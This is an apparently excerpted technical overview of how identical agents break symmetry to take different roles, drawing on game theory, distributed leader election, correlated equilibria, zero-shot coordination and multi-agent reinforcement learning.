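Hofstadter's answer is about commitment, but the objection also depends on who gets the money. The rules forbid the winner to share it. Suppose instead that the twenty people are a team that shares any prize equally. If someone rolls the wrong number and replies anyway, the team wins when none of the other nineteen replies, which has a probability of 38%. If that person stays silent, the team wins when exactly one of the others replies, which also has a probability of 38%. Nobody gains by disobeying the die, so they need no special willpower to follow it.

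### Why changing one agent doesn't help

The two probabilities are equal because of a general result about common-payoff games, in which every agent receives the same payoff. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves this result. Suppose that all the agents follow the same strategy, and that no small change to it, made by all of them at once, would increase their payoff. Then no agent can increase the payoff by changing its own strategy alone, however large the change.

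The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one agent could help the team by switching to some action. Every agent could instead shift a tiny amount of probability to that action. If the shift is small enough, then when it has any effect, it will nearly always change just one agent's action, which by assumption helps on average. The small shared change would therefore increase the payoff, contradicting the premise that no such change could.

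Emmons and colleagues illustrate the result with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The taxis earn 2 if they make both trips and 1 if they both drive to the same place. If each tosses a fair coin, they earn 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because whichever trip it chooses, the other will choose the same one half the time.

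This matters when a designer trains one policy (the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action) and runs a copy of it in every agent, as is common. If the shared policy has reached such an optimum, training one copy further while the others stay fixed can't improve the team's result, so at least two agents have to change. The theorem also explains why fair coins are an equilibrium in the splitting game if every agent receives the team's total, but not if each agent keeps its own pay, because each then prefers A.

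The taxis' balance is fragile, however. If one starts driving to work 60% of the time, the other does best by always going home, and the team earns 1.6. The first then does best by always driving to work, and the team earns 2. Emmons and colleagues proved that, outside some special cases, a symmetric optimum that involves randomness cannot withstand small changes by several agents at once. A designer who wants the agents to separate can use this fragility, because a small difference between them gives each a reason to move further from the other.

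To estimate how common such cases are, they generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best symmetric strategy they found was fragile in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the number of players and actions. It was never fragile in the coordination games they generated, where the highest payoff always went to agents that matched.

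Sometimes the best symmetric strategy is for every agent to take the same action. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all take action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes *b* and the other nine take *c*, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, they would achieve the split only 39% of the time. The reward for the split would therefore have to be about 2.6 times the reward for all taking *a* before ten identical robots should attempt it. If the robots had assigned roles, they should choose the split for any gain.

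### More rounds without chance

Trying again after a failure does not help a team of identical agents if they are deterministic. Dana Angluin proved this in 1980 for networks of processors that all run the same program, have no names or numbers, and must elect exactly one of themselves as leader.

The lecture notes *Leader election* present the argument for processors in a ring. The processors all start in the same state, so they all send the same messages. Each then receives the same messages as the others and moves to the same new state. This repeats at every step, so if one processor ever declares itself the leader, all of them do so at the same moment.

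Processors can fail to elect a single leader even when they aren't all in the same state. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* describes a ring of four in which only opposite processors are always in the same state. If one becomes the leader, so does the one opposite, and the ring has two leaders. If none does, the program runs forever.

Communication alone therefore doesn't solve the problem. Two identical deterministic agents will always make the same proposals as each other, however long they talk. They need some difference between them, such as different names, different positions in the network or separate random draws. Language models can usually rely on random draws, since their output is partly random.

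### More rounds with chance

With two agents and two jobs, the simplest method is for both to choose at random until they differ and then keep their jobs. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so they lose one round on average before they split. The chance that they still haven't split after ten rounds is less than one in a thousand. In the splitting game, the team loses 4 on average this way, so over a hundred rounds it would earn about 396 out of a possible 400.

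Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2010), in *Symmetric players in repeated games*, analyse the same method for *n* agents and *n* jobs. After each round, the agents learn only whether all of them chose different jobs. If not, everyone draws again. Once they succeed, each agent has a different job, which also serves as its name. The agents can then follow any plan that gives different instructions to different names.

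This works well for two or three agents but badly for eight, who succeed in only 0.24% of rounds. The team succeeds much sooner if each agent also learns whether anyone else chose its job and which jobs are taken. Agents that are alone on a job then keep it, and only those that clashed draw again from the remaining jobs. The table compares the average number of rounds the team needs, including the successful one.

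| Agents and jobs | Everyone draws again | Only agents that clashed draw again |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 416 | 4.4 |

A team can also use chance to elect a leader, who then assigns the jobs. Itai and Rodeh designed such a method for a ring of processors. Every processor starts as a candidate, and in each phase, each of the *a* remaining candidates volunteers with probability 1/*a*. Each volunteer sends a token around the ring, and every processor counts the tokens to learn how many volunteered. A single volunteer becomes the leader. If there are several, only they remain candidates in the next phase, and if there are none, the same candidates try again.

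Each phase resembles the Platonia dilemma, but a failed phase with several volunteers still reduces the number of candidates. In large rings, the method takes about 2.44 phases on average, compared with 2.72 if all the processors started afresh each time. The average stays below 2.72 for rings of any size. However, the method requires knowing the number of processors, and Itai and Rodeh proved that identical processors can't always compute that number with certainty.

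If all the agents can see one another's messages, they can each draw a random number and rank themselves by the results. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) uses this method inside a trained policy. When eight agents each draw a number from one to a million, a tie occurs in about three of every 100,000 rounds.

Radio devices solve the same kind of problem many times a second. When two nearby stations transmit on one channel at once, their signals usually garble each other, so each time slot needs exactly one sender. If *n* stations with messages to send each transmit with probability 1/*n*, about 37% of slots (again 1/*e*) have exactly one sender. But the stations rarely know *n*, so many systems, including Wi-Fi, use random backoff. After a collision, each station waits a random number of slots before trying again. If it collides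 again, it draws from a range about twice as wide. Repeated collisions are a sign that the channel is busy, so the stations spread their transmissions over more slots without having to count one another.

All of these methods assume that the agents will take whatever job they draw. Self-interested agents may not, especially if the jobs are permanent. Suppose two agents play the splitting game repeatedly, keep their jobs once they split, and value each round at 90% of the one before. An agent that takes B will earn 1 in every later round while its partner earns 3, so it is worth losing many rounds for a chance at A. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent takes A about 95% of the time, and they take eleven rounds on average to split. On average, each does no better than if it had accepted B at the start.

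The problem is worst if the inferior job pays nothing. Kuzmics and colleagues proved that identical, patient, self-interested agents then can't reach an equilibrium in which one always gets the paid job and the other never does. Neither agent would ever risk drawing the unpaid job, so both would keep choosing the paid one and clash forever.

### Matching without shared names

Identical agents can match easily only if they have the same names for their actions. For example, two people might see the same unlabelled pictures on a screen, shuffled separately for each person, and win if they click on the same one. The rule "click on the first one" doesn't guarantee a match, because the first picture may be different for each of them. Unless one picture stands out, they can only guess.

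*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies how players with identical preferences, who want only to coordinate, should play such games when they are repeated. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) explains that Haller and Crawford restrict the players to "attainable" strategies. Under this restriction, a player can't treat two actions differently until something distinguishes them, and two players in indistinguishable positions have to use the same strategy. The outcomes of early rounds can supply these distinctions.

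With two pictures, the players match half the time in the first round. If they fail and then learn what each clicked on, they can tell the pictures apart as "the one I chose" and "the one my partner chose". If both stick to their own choice or both switch, they fail again. To match, one has to stick and the other switch, so they now face an anti-coordination game. They can do no better than toss coins, and they need two rounds on average, just as in the splitting game.

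Matching is easier with three pictures than with two. If the players choose different pictures in the first round, only one picture remains that neither chose, so both click on it in the second round and are certain to match. On average, they need 1.67 rounds.

With more pictures, the players can always go back to tossing coins to decide whether to stick or switch. If there are *k* pictures, they succeed in the first round with probability 1/*k*, and after a failure they need two more rounds on average. The overall average is 3 − 2/*k* rounds, which is 2.8 for ten pictures and never more than three. Other rules are sometimes faster, such as the one for three pictures.

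*The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) compares all games of a given size in which two players either both win or both lose, by how long the best strategy takes on average. It takes longest in games where the players have to pick the same option from several indistinguishable ones. Anti-coordination is therefore not harder in every respect, because identical agents need a way to tell their actions apart to match, just as they need a way to tell themselves apart to differ.

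Once the players have matched, Haller and Crawford let them use that success as a precedent and keep matching by repeating the same pair of actions. Goyal and Janssen object that the players can't deduce this rule by reasoning alone. With two actions, they would match just as often if both switched every round. If one player repeats and the other switches, they won't keep matching. More observations don't show them which rule to follow, because any finite history fits many rules. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need an existing convention before they can learn another.

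This objection is less of a problem for copies of one program, since the designer can write "keep the job that worked" into all of them. With agents from different designers, one designer's agents might keep their jobs after a successful split while another's rotate them, so the group could clash again right after its first success.

### Chance when agents have neighbours

Random moves can also help agents on a network, where each one needs to differ only from its neighbours. Suppose two neighbours in a ring of four agents have chosen A and the other two have chosen B. Only two of the four links connect agents that differ, yet no agent gains by switching alone, so agents that move only when they gain will never leave this arrangement.

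Suppose one of the agents on A switches to B at random. It still matches one neighbour and differs from the other, so the number of successful links stays the same. But its neighbour on B now matches both of its neighbours. That agent gains by switching to A, and then all four links succeed.

Once the ring has succeeded, random moves only do harm, because an agent that switches clashes with both of its neighbours. It is safer for agents to move at random only while they clash with someone, which each can check by looking at its neighbours.

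## Assigning roles by labels, conventions and shared signals

Identical agents that rely on chance lose rounds or payoff. Agents that can tell themselves apart can avoid this loss. The difference between them doesn't have to affect how well either can do a job, as long as both notice it and use it in the same way to assign roles.

### Labels

John Maynard Smith, who helped develop the hawk-dove game, coined the term "uncorrelated asymmetry" for a difference that players can see but that does not affect their payoffs. The best-known example is ownership of a territory, since when two animals contest a patch of ground, one of them was usually there first. In what biologists call the bourgeois strategy, an animal fights if it is the owner and backs down if it is the intruder.

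Suppose the territory is worth 2 and losing a fight subtracts 4. Without a label, in equilibrium each animal plays hawk half the time and averages 0.5. If they all follow the bourgeois rule, nobody fights, and an animal that is the owner half the time averages 1. One that always fought would get 2 as the owner but lose 1 on average as the intruder, for an overall average of 0.5. One that always backed down would also average 0.5, so no animal gains by breaking the rule. In the model, the opposite rule, under which the owner leaves, is just as stable, though biologists consider it less plausible.

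The same method solves the splitting game. Each agent gets a different number and the instruction "the lower number takes A". In any pair, exactly one agent has the lower number, so they always take different jobs and earn the full 4. This split is an equilibrium, so neither agent gains by breaking the rule alone. The agents can be deterministic copies of one program, and they need no practice rounds.

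A number like this only identifies an agent, while other labels also fix its task. Suppose half the robots in a fleet are labelled "A" and half "B", and each takes the task on its label. If they meet in random pairs, about half of the pairs will have two robots with the same letter, and those pairs earn nothing. The average is 2 per pair, which is no better than tossing coins. Unique numbers can avoid these clashes because they put any two robots in order, but a rule such as "odd numbers take A" loses this advantage, since two odd-numbered robots clash. Task labels make sense when the jobs need different tools or skills and someone makes sure that each team has one robot of each type.

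In a larger team, the agent with the lowest number can take job 1, the next lowest job 2, and so on. This requires every agent to have the same list of who is present. Suppose agent 2 of four drops out. Agent 4 notices and moves up to job 3, but agent 3 doesn't notice and stays in job 3, so both do the same job.

Aircraft collision-avoidance systems use a rule of this kind. When two planes are on course to collide, one should climb and the other descend, and the systems have seconds to settle which. Each plane's transponder has its own address, called a Mode S address. According to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), the plane with the lower address is the "master" and controls the choice. The address has nothing to do with which plane is the better one to take charge. According to the report, the priority rule meant that a change engineers had proposed to the logic for reversing the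 advice during an encounter could help in only half of the cases in one problem category.

### How a convention sustains itself

A label is useless without a rule for using it. "The higher number takes A" would work as well as "the lower number takes A", but following either rule is sensible only if the partner follows it too.

Suppose a share *q* of possible partners give A to the agent with the lower number and the rest give it to the agent with the higher. An agent with the lower number expects 3*q* from taking A and 1 − *q* from taking B, so it takes A if *q* is above 1/4. An agent with the higher number expects *q* from taking B and 3(1 − *q*) from taking A, so it takes B only if *q* is above 3/4. When *q* is above 3/4, everyone therefore has a reason to follow the "lower number" rule, and the convention sustains itself. When *q* is below 1/4, the opposite convention sustains itself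 in the same way. When *q* is between 1/4 and 3/4, both agents prefer A, and they clash even though each can see who has the lower number.

A designer can shrink this middle zone by rewarding each agent with the team's total payoff. The lower-numbered agent then earns 4*q* by taking A and 4(1 − *q*) by taking B, so it follows whichever rule is more common, and so does its partner.

People often predict each other's choices by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out. When Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't talk beforehand, the most common answer was Grand Central Terminal at noon. A focal point helps people who need to match, but it can hurt when they need to differ. If job A stands out because it comes first in the alphabet, two agents that choose whatever stands out will both take it. They need an assignment of agents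 to jobs that stands out, such as "whoever arrived first takes the first job".

A convention can work perfectly in testing and still fail when agents from different developers meet. Suppose one developer has the agent with the lower number take A and the agent with the higher number take B, while a second developer does the reverse. Each tests its agents with copies of themselves, and they earn 4 every time. When an agent from the first developer meets one from the second, both take A if the first has the lower number, and both take B if it has the higher. They earn nothing either way, whereas two agents tossing coins would average 2.

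### Working with a partner from another developer

Researchers call the problem of working with such a partner zero-shot coordination. Developers train their agents separately, and the agents then have to work together without any joint practice. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* what learning method the developers should agree on if they don't yet know which tasks their agents will face. Their example is self-driving cars from different firms.

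The usual method is self-play, in which an agent trains with itself as its partner. Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers to show what goes wrong. Two players each pull one lever without talking. If they pull the same one, they each get a reward of 1 for any of the first nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine because their reward is higher, but another developer's agent may have settled on a different one. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers from each other, so two strangers who each pick one of them match with probability 1/9, for an expected reward of about 0.11. They would do far better if they both pulled the tenth, which stands out because its reward is different.

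Other-play is a training method that finds this answer. It uses symmetries, which are relabellings of the game that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. Here, any shuffle of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximizes the expected payoff *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximizes the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random symmetry and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. "Both pull lever 3" now earns only 0.11 because the shuffle usually sends the partner to another lever, while "both pull the 0.9 lever" still earns 0.9 because no shuffle moves it. In practice, the developer gives each agent its own randomly relabelled copy of the task in every training episode.

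In tests with the levers, the other-play agents earned 0.9 both with their training partners and with strangers. Self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with strangers. Hu and colleagues also tried the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Other-play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with separately trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people.

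The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons in the same way. Someone who expects to meet self-play agents should pull one of the other nine, because self-play agents never pull the 0.9 lever.

Other-play doesn't always find a way to split up either. If both agents in the splitting game receive the team's total, swapping the names of the jobs changes nothing, so the method has no basis for choosing one split over the other. It earns 2 on average, the same as coin tosses. But if one agent were slightly better at job A, so that the team earned 4.1 when that agent took it, other-play would choose that split every time.

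### Which tie-breaks can strangers share?

Other-play can also have several best answers. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show this with a game of two levers and two rounds. The players gain 1 if they match in a round and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. They can only guess in the first round, and they guess again if they don't match. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan earns 0.5 on average. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every first-round match is followed by a mismatch, and the average falls to −0.5.

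Goyal and Janssen raised this objection to learning from precedent, and the problem also occurs in practice. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents by other-play, some learned to repeat and others to switch.

Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is a shared tie-breaking rule. A neural network with fixed random weights assigns a number to any record of play. Each developer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with this network and keeps the one with the highest average score. Separately trained agents then did nearly as well together as is theoretically possible. Treutlein and colleagues also formally stated the problem that Hu and colleagues had posed, and proved that other-play with such a rule is an optimal solution to it.

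Treutlein and colleagues then object that this solution requires the developers to share the network's random weights, which is the kind of arbitrary agreement zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They would accept "repeat what worked" but not a random scoring function, because developers might arrive at "repeat what worked" independently through a shared preference for simple rules.

Their other example is closer to role assignment. Two players again try to choose the same lever, but one has an extra task in a later round. If they fail to match at first, one should switch and the other stay. Other-play uses the extra task to decide who switches. Treutlein and colleagues consider this choice arbitrary and would prefer both players to randomize, even though that earns less under the formal definition.

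Like ownership among animals, the extra task distinguishes the players but doesn't determine which of them should switch. Whether developers can rely on it depends on what they can agree on beforehand. The rule "the lower address is the master" is as arbitrary as a random seed, but it works for aircraft because it is published and they all use it. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a central authority could recommend a tie-breaking rule. For cases without such an authority, they propose a different version of the problem, in which developers may share general ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague.

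Rules that seem obvious can also fail. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* comes before *Katze*, so alphabetical order can give opposite answers to agents that read the same task in different languages. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and reports that language models can differ on which of two opposite conventions is the natural one.

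### Private recommendations

Agents can also take their roles from an outside event, such as a coin toss. In a correlated equilibrium, each agent receives a recommended action based on a signal, and none gains by deviating if the others follow their recommendations. The economist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. His 1987 paper *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* illustrates it with Chicken, using the payoffs given earlier, including 0 each for a crash.

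Without a signal, each driver yields with probability 2/3 in the symmetric equilibrium. Yielding earns 6 if the other driver also yields and 2 if the other dares, an average of 14/3, or about 4.67. Daring earns 7 if the other driver yields and 0 if both dare, which gives the same average. The drivers crash one time in nine.

Now suppose a mediator draws one of three cards, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own part.

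| Card | Driver 1 hears | Driver 2 hears | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dare | yield | 7, 2 |
| 2 | yield | yield | 6, 6 |
| 3 | yield | dare | 2, 7 |

If both obey, each averages (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5, and they never crash. To see whether either would disobey, consider what each driver can infer:

- A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield". Daring earns 7 and yielding would earn 6, so the driver obeys.
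- A driver who hears "yield" knows only that the card is one of two, so the other is equally likely to dare or yield. Yielding earns 2 or 6, an average of 4. Daring would earn 0 or 7, an average of 3.5, so the driver obeys.

The plan depends on secrecy, because if both drivers could see card 2, each would know the other was about to yield, and each would dare. With a public signal, they could only take turns at daring, which would give each an average of 4.5, less than they get in the mixed equilibrium.

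The mediator can do slightly better by drawing card 2 more often. If card 2 has probability *r* and the other two cards are equally likely, a driver who hears "yield" obeys as long as *r* is no more than 1/2. When *r* is 1/2, each driver averages 5.25. Their total of 10.5 is the highest that any correlated equilibrium gives, though it is below the 12 they would earn if both always yielded. In general, the conditions for obedience are linear inequalities, so a designer can find the best plan with standard linear programming software.

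The splitting game doesn't need secrecy, because each agent wants to follow its instruction even when it knows the other's. A public coin flip is enough. Agent 1 takes A on heads, and agent 2 takes A on tails. Together they earn 4 every time, averaging 2 each. However, a public signal can assign roles only to agents that already have distinct labels. Two deterministic copies without labels would both see heads and take the same job.

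### Learning to use a meaningless signal

Agents without names can still use a public signal if they can randomize and have time to learn. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) describes a method for radio devices that share a few channels. The signal can be anything that keeps changing and that all the devices observe, such as a clock or the decimal part of a share price. The devices learn what to do for each value of the signal, since the signal itself carries no instructions.

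Each device keeps a table with one entry for every value of the signal. The entry is either a channel or "stay quiet", and at the start every entry is a random channel. When a value comes up, the device follows these steps:

1. If the entry is a channel, it transmits there. If nobody else does, it keeps the entry for good.
2. If it collides with another device, it changes the entry to "stay quiet" with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it alone.
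3. If the entry is "stay quiet", it listens to a random channel. If that channel is free, it writes the channel into its table.

For example, suppose two devices share one channel and observe a signal that is either red or green. After a collision, each backs off with probability *p* = 1/2. Both transmit on the first red and collide. Half the time, exactly one then backs off, and the other keeps the channel whenever the signal is red. A quarter of the time, neither backs off, and they collide again at the next red. In the remaining quarter, both back off, hear silence at the next red, and both transmit again at the red after that. On average, 2.5 reds pass without a successful transmission before they settle. They settle who transmits on green separately, so it may be a different device.

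In general, each collision removes a share *p* of the competing devices on average, so the number falls quickly. The last collision may remove all of them, in which case they start again, but the chance of ending with exactly one is always more than 1 − *p*. With *N* devices, *C* channels and *K* signal values, Cigler and Faltings proved that the expected number of steps until every table is settled grows no faster than

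(*K* log *K* + 2*K*) × *C*/(1 − *p*) × (*C* + (log *N*)/*p*)

Learning time depends on the number of devices only through its logarithm, so adding more devices slows learning very little. When learning ends, every channel has exactly one user for each signal value. The result is a correlated equilibrium, even though nobody designed the recommendations.

More signal values make the outcome fairer but take longer to learn. With one value and one channel, a single device gets the channel every time, whereas with many values each device wins some of them by chance. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when all shares are equal, and derive *CK*/(*CK* + *N* − *C*) for their method with *N* devices, *C* channels and *K* signal values. Two devices on one channel need more than nine signal values to get above 0.9, while 64 devices on one channel need more than 567.

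Other engineers have used the method in a real wireless network, with the transmitted data as the signal. According to Cigler and Faltings, the method carried two to three times as much traffic as methods based on random access. However, a new device takes too much from the others if it claims every slot, and gets too little if it claims only a fair share, because it collides every time it transmits, while each established device collides only occasionally and so backs off less.

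The method also assumes that devices will back off. A device that never backs off, which researchers call the "bully" strategy, will drive the others away. Danassis and Faltings (2018), in *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, add monitors that count successful uses of each resource and punish any agent that exceeds its quota. With 64 agents and 8 resources, the signal has eight values and each agent may use a resource on only one of those values, so all get equal shares. Danassis and Faltings proved that sufficiently patient agents then gain almost nothing by breaking the rule.

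In their simulations, agents settled over a hundred times faster than agents using standard trial-and-error learning algorithms. But learning still lowered their total scores. Each success added 1 point, each collision subtracted 1, and agents valued each round at 99% of the one before. With four agents and two resources, each agent scored about 45 in total, compared with 50 if turns had been assigned. With 64 agents and eight resources, each scored about −5, compared with 12.5 for assigned turns. So the method suits groups that stay together long enough to recover the early losses.

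*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) applies the idea to agents whose neural-network policies receive the current signal value as an extra input. According to the paper, the technique is not a panacea, even for the kind of task studied.

### Messages

It might be easier to let the agents talk. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) tested this with people. Pairs played the game once, and in some versions one or both players could first make a non-binding announcement of which action they planned to take. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) gives the results, along with those of the same team's later experiments on the stag hunt.

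| Communication before play | Battle of the sexes: pairs that coordinated | Stag hunt: pairs that both hunted the stag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | almost none |
| One player announces | 95% | 53% |
| Both announce at once | 55% | 90% |
| Both announce at once, three rounds | 63% | – |

In the battle of the sexes, one player has to insist and the other has to concede. If only one of them speaks, that player announces their favourite and the other goes along with it. But when both speak at once, both tend to announce their own favourite. They still have to settle who concedes, so choosing what to announce becomes another anti-coordination game.

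More rounds of messages give two agents in the splitting game more chances to say different things. If they care only about the team's total, they can each toss a coin to choose what to announce, then act on the first pair of announcements that differ. With three rounds of messages before the final choice, they have four chances to split, so they fail one time in sixteen.

Self-interested agents gain much less. Crawford describes a model by the economist Joseph Farrell in which players randomize their announcements and stick to the first pair that forms an equilibrium. With one round of messages, each agent in the splitting game announces A with probability 0.9, because conceding would leave it with the worse job. Their expected total rises only from 1.5 to 1.95. More rounds never raise it above 2, half of what they could earn.

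The stag hunt has no roles to assign. Each hunter only needs reassurance that the other will hunt the stag, so it helps if both say they will. But Crawford reports that these promises were much less credible in a version where a player benefits when the partner hunts the stag, whatever the player intends to do. The stag hunt described earlier is like this, since a hunter who goes for a hare earns 3 if the other goes for the stag and 2 otherwise.

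One-way talk also worked better in a more recent experiment, *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), in which people played a battle of the sexes with private information about their own preferences. Players earned more when only one of them could speak, and about 80% of messages were truthful.

One-way talk works so well partly because the experimenters chose the speaker in advance. Identical agents would first have to settle which of them speaks, which is also an anti-coordination problem. They can settle this by number, or each can wait a random length of time and let whoever speaks first decide.

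### A central assigner

The most direct method is to let one agent, or a separate program, assign the jobs. The assigner can take each agent's abilities into account and handle many agents at once. But Danassis and Faltings point out that the agents have to report their plans and preferences, which takes time and gives self-interested agents a reason to lie, and that they may not trust the instructions they get back. The whole team also stops if its only assigner fails.

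People mostly follow recommendations when it is in their interest. In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, Forges and Ray (2024) review recent experiments with mediators and conclude that a vast majority of participants obeyed, though it is hard to establish why. But the content of the recommendation matters. In an experiment that Crawford describes, players coordinated 98% of the time when a public announcement suggested an efficient outcome that treated them equally, and 40% of the time without a suggestion. When the announcement suggested an unequal outcome, they followed it only 16% of the time, although that outcome was also an equilibrium. A human team may therefore resist an assigner who gives some members better jobs than others, even when nobody can gain by refusing alone.

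The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique numbers and a shared rule | Agents that know one another's numbers | Very little, but the same agents get the better jobs | Agents disagree about who is present, or follow opposite rules |
| Labels that fix the task | Teams with the right mix of labels | Less flexibility | Two agents with the same label meet, or one drops out |
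| Convention or focal point | A shared expectation about who does what | Nothing once it exists | Developers choose opposite conventions, or both agents take the option that stands out |
| Other-play | A shared training method and known symmetries | Often a lower payoff than a convention would give | Several plans are equally good, or the partner trained differently |
| Private recommendations | A trusted mediator and private channels | Running the mediator | Agents see each other's recommendations or gain by disobeying |
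| Learning from a common signal | A changing public signal, feedback on collisions, and randomness | Collisions while learning | The group changes too often, or an agent refuses to back off |
| Simultaneous messages | A common language and randomness | Time for several rounds | Both keep announcing the same job |
| One-way message | A way to choose the speaker | One message, and the speaker usually takes the better job | Both try to speak, or the message gets lost |
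| Central assigner | Information about the agents and jobs | Communication and delay | The assigner breaks down, or agents lie to it or ignore it |

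## Training agents to take different roles

A designer can let agents learn their roles by trial and error instead of assigning them. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to make the actions that brought the most reward more likely. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once and all receive the same reward, such as 1 for winning a match. Each policy is usually a neural network, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights.

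The usual shortcut is to train one network and run a copy of it in every agent, which is called parameter sharing. One shared network takes less memory than a separate network for each agent, and it learns from every agent's experience. The copies can still act differently if they observe different things. For example, the same policy can send a robot on the left to the left-hand target and a robot on the right to the right-hand one. Parameter sharing fails when agents have to respond differently to the same observation.

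### The XOR game

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with the XOR game. Two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. (XOR is short for "exclusive or", a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) The XOR game is the splitting game with a shared reward instead of unequal rewards.

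As in the splitting game, two agents that both choose A with probability *p* differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so a shared policy never earns more than 0.5 on average. More training can't raise the average above 0.5, because it pushes the policy towards a coin toss. The slope of the average reward is 2 − 4*p*, so training raises *p* when it is below 1/2 and lowers it when it is above.

Published scores for this game depend on how the agents use their shared trained policy. If each agent samples an action from the policy's probabilities, the team scores up to 0.5. If each takes the most probable action (acting greedily), or if the policy is deterministic, both agents make the same choice and the team scores 0.

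The loss from sharing a policy can grow quickly with the size of the team. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an even number *n* of agents divided into two fixed halves. The team earns 1 only if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round. If every agent chooses 0 with probability θ, each of these two outcomes has probability θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ². This is at most 1/2ⁿ, reached at θ = 1/2, so a team with the best shared policy earns 2/2ⁿ on average. Agents with separate policies could earn 1, so a team of four loses seven eighths of its possible reward by sharing.

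The loss is this steep because the task specifies which agents belong to each half. If a team of four could split into halves in any way, six of the sixteen combinations of actions would succeed instead of two. The table compares the best a shared policy can do on these tasks and on one where every agent needs a different job.

| Agents | Two fixed halves | Any equal split | All on different jobs |
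|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 27% | 0.24% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 20% | 0.0001% |

### Value decomposition

Some methods learn a value for each joint action, which is the reward the team can expect from it. But sixteen agents with five actions each have about 150 billion joint actions. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, therefore split the team's value into one value per agent and add these up. Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest value, but this shortcut also causes trouble in both coordination and anti-coordination games.

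No such sum can represent the XOR game. Write *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ for the two agents' values. The two successful cells require

*Q*₁(A) + *Q*₂(B) = 1 and *Q*₁(B) + *Q*₂(A) = 1,

so the four values add up to 2. The two failures require

*Q*₁(A) + *Q*₂(A) = 0 and *Q*₁(B) + *Q*₂(B) = 0,

so the same four values add up to 0, which is a contradiction. In the matching version, where the team earns 1 for choosing the same action, the ones and zeros trade places and the same contradiction appears. If all four combinations are equally common in training, the closest sum gives each of them 0.5, which tells the agents nothing about what to choose.

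Fu and colleagues proved that more flexible ways of combining the values also fail if they require every best joint action to consist of each agent's own best action. The XOR game has two best joint actions, in which one agent takes A and the other takes B. If agent 1 prefers A, the method must rate the joint action in which agent 1 takes B and agent 2 takes A as inferior. If neither agent has a preference, the method rates all four combinations equally.

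Value decomposition misrepresents both the XOR game and its matching version, but agents can still choose the right actions. Suppose that in the XOR game, agent 1 mostly takes A and agent 2 mostly takes B during training. The closest sum then gives that combination the highest value, and the agents keep choosing it. With parameter sharing, the agents use one value network, so they compute the same values and, unless they break ties at random, make the same choice. That earns them 1 in the matching version but 0 in the XOR game.

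### Shared and separate policies compared

In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this by training teams of *n* agents, each with *n* actions to choose from, on both kinds of game. In the splitting game, *k* agents that choose the same action earn 1/*k* each, so an agent earns 1 if no one else chooses its action. In the matching game, an agent earns 1/(*n* − *k* + 1) if *k* agents, including itself, choose its action, so everyone earns 1 if they all match. The agents play ten rounds and can see everyone's previous choices. The last column of the table gives the expected reward if every agent chooses at random, calculated from these payoffs.

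| Game | Agents | Shared policy | Shared policy, numbered agents | Separate policies | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Splitting | 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
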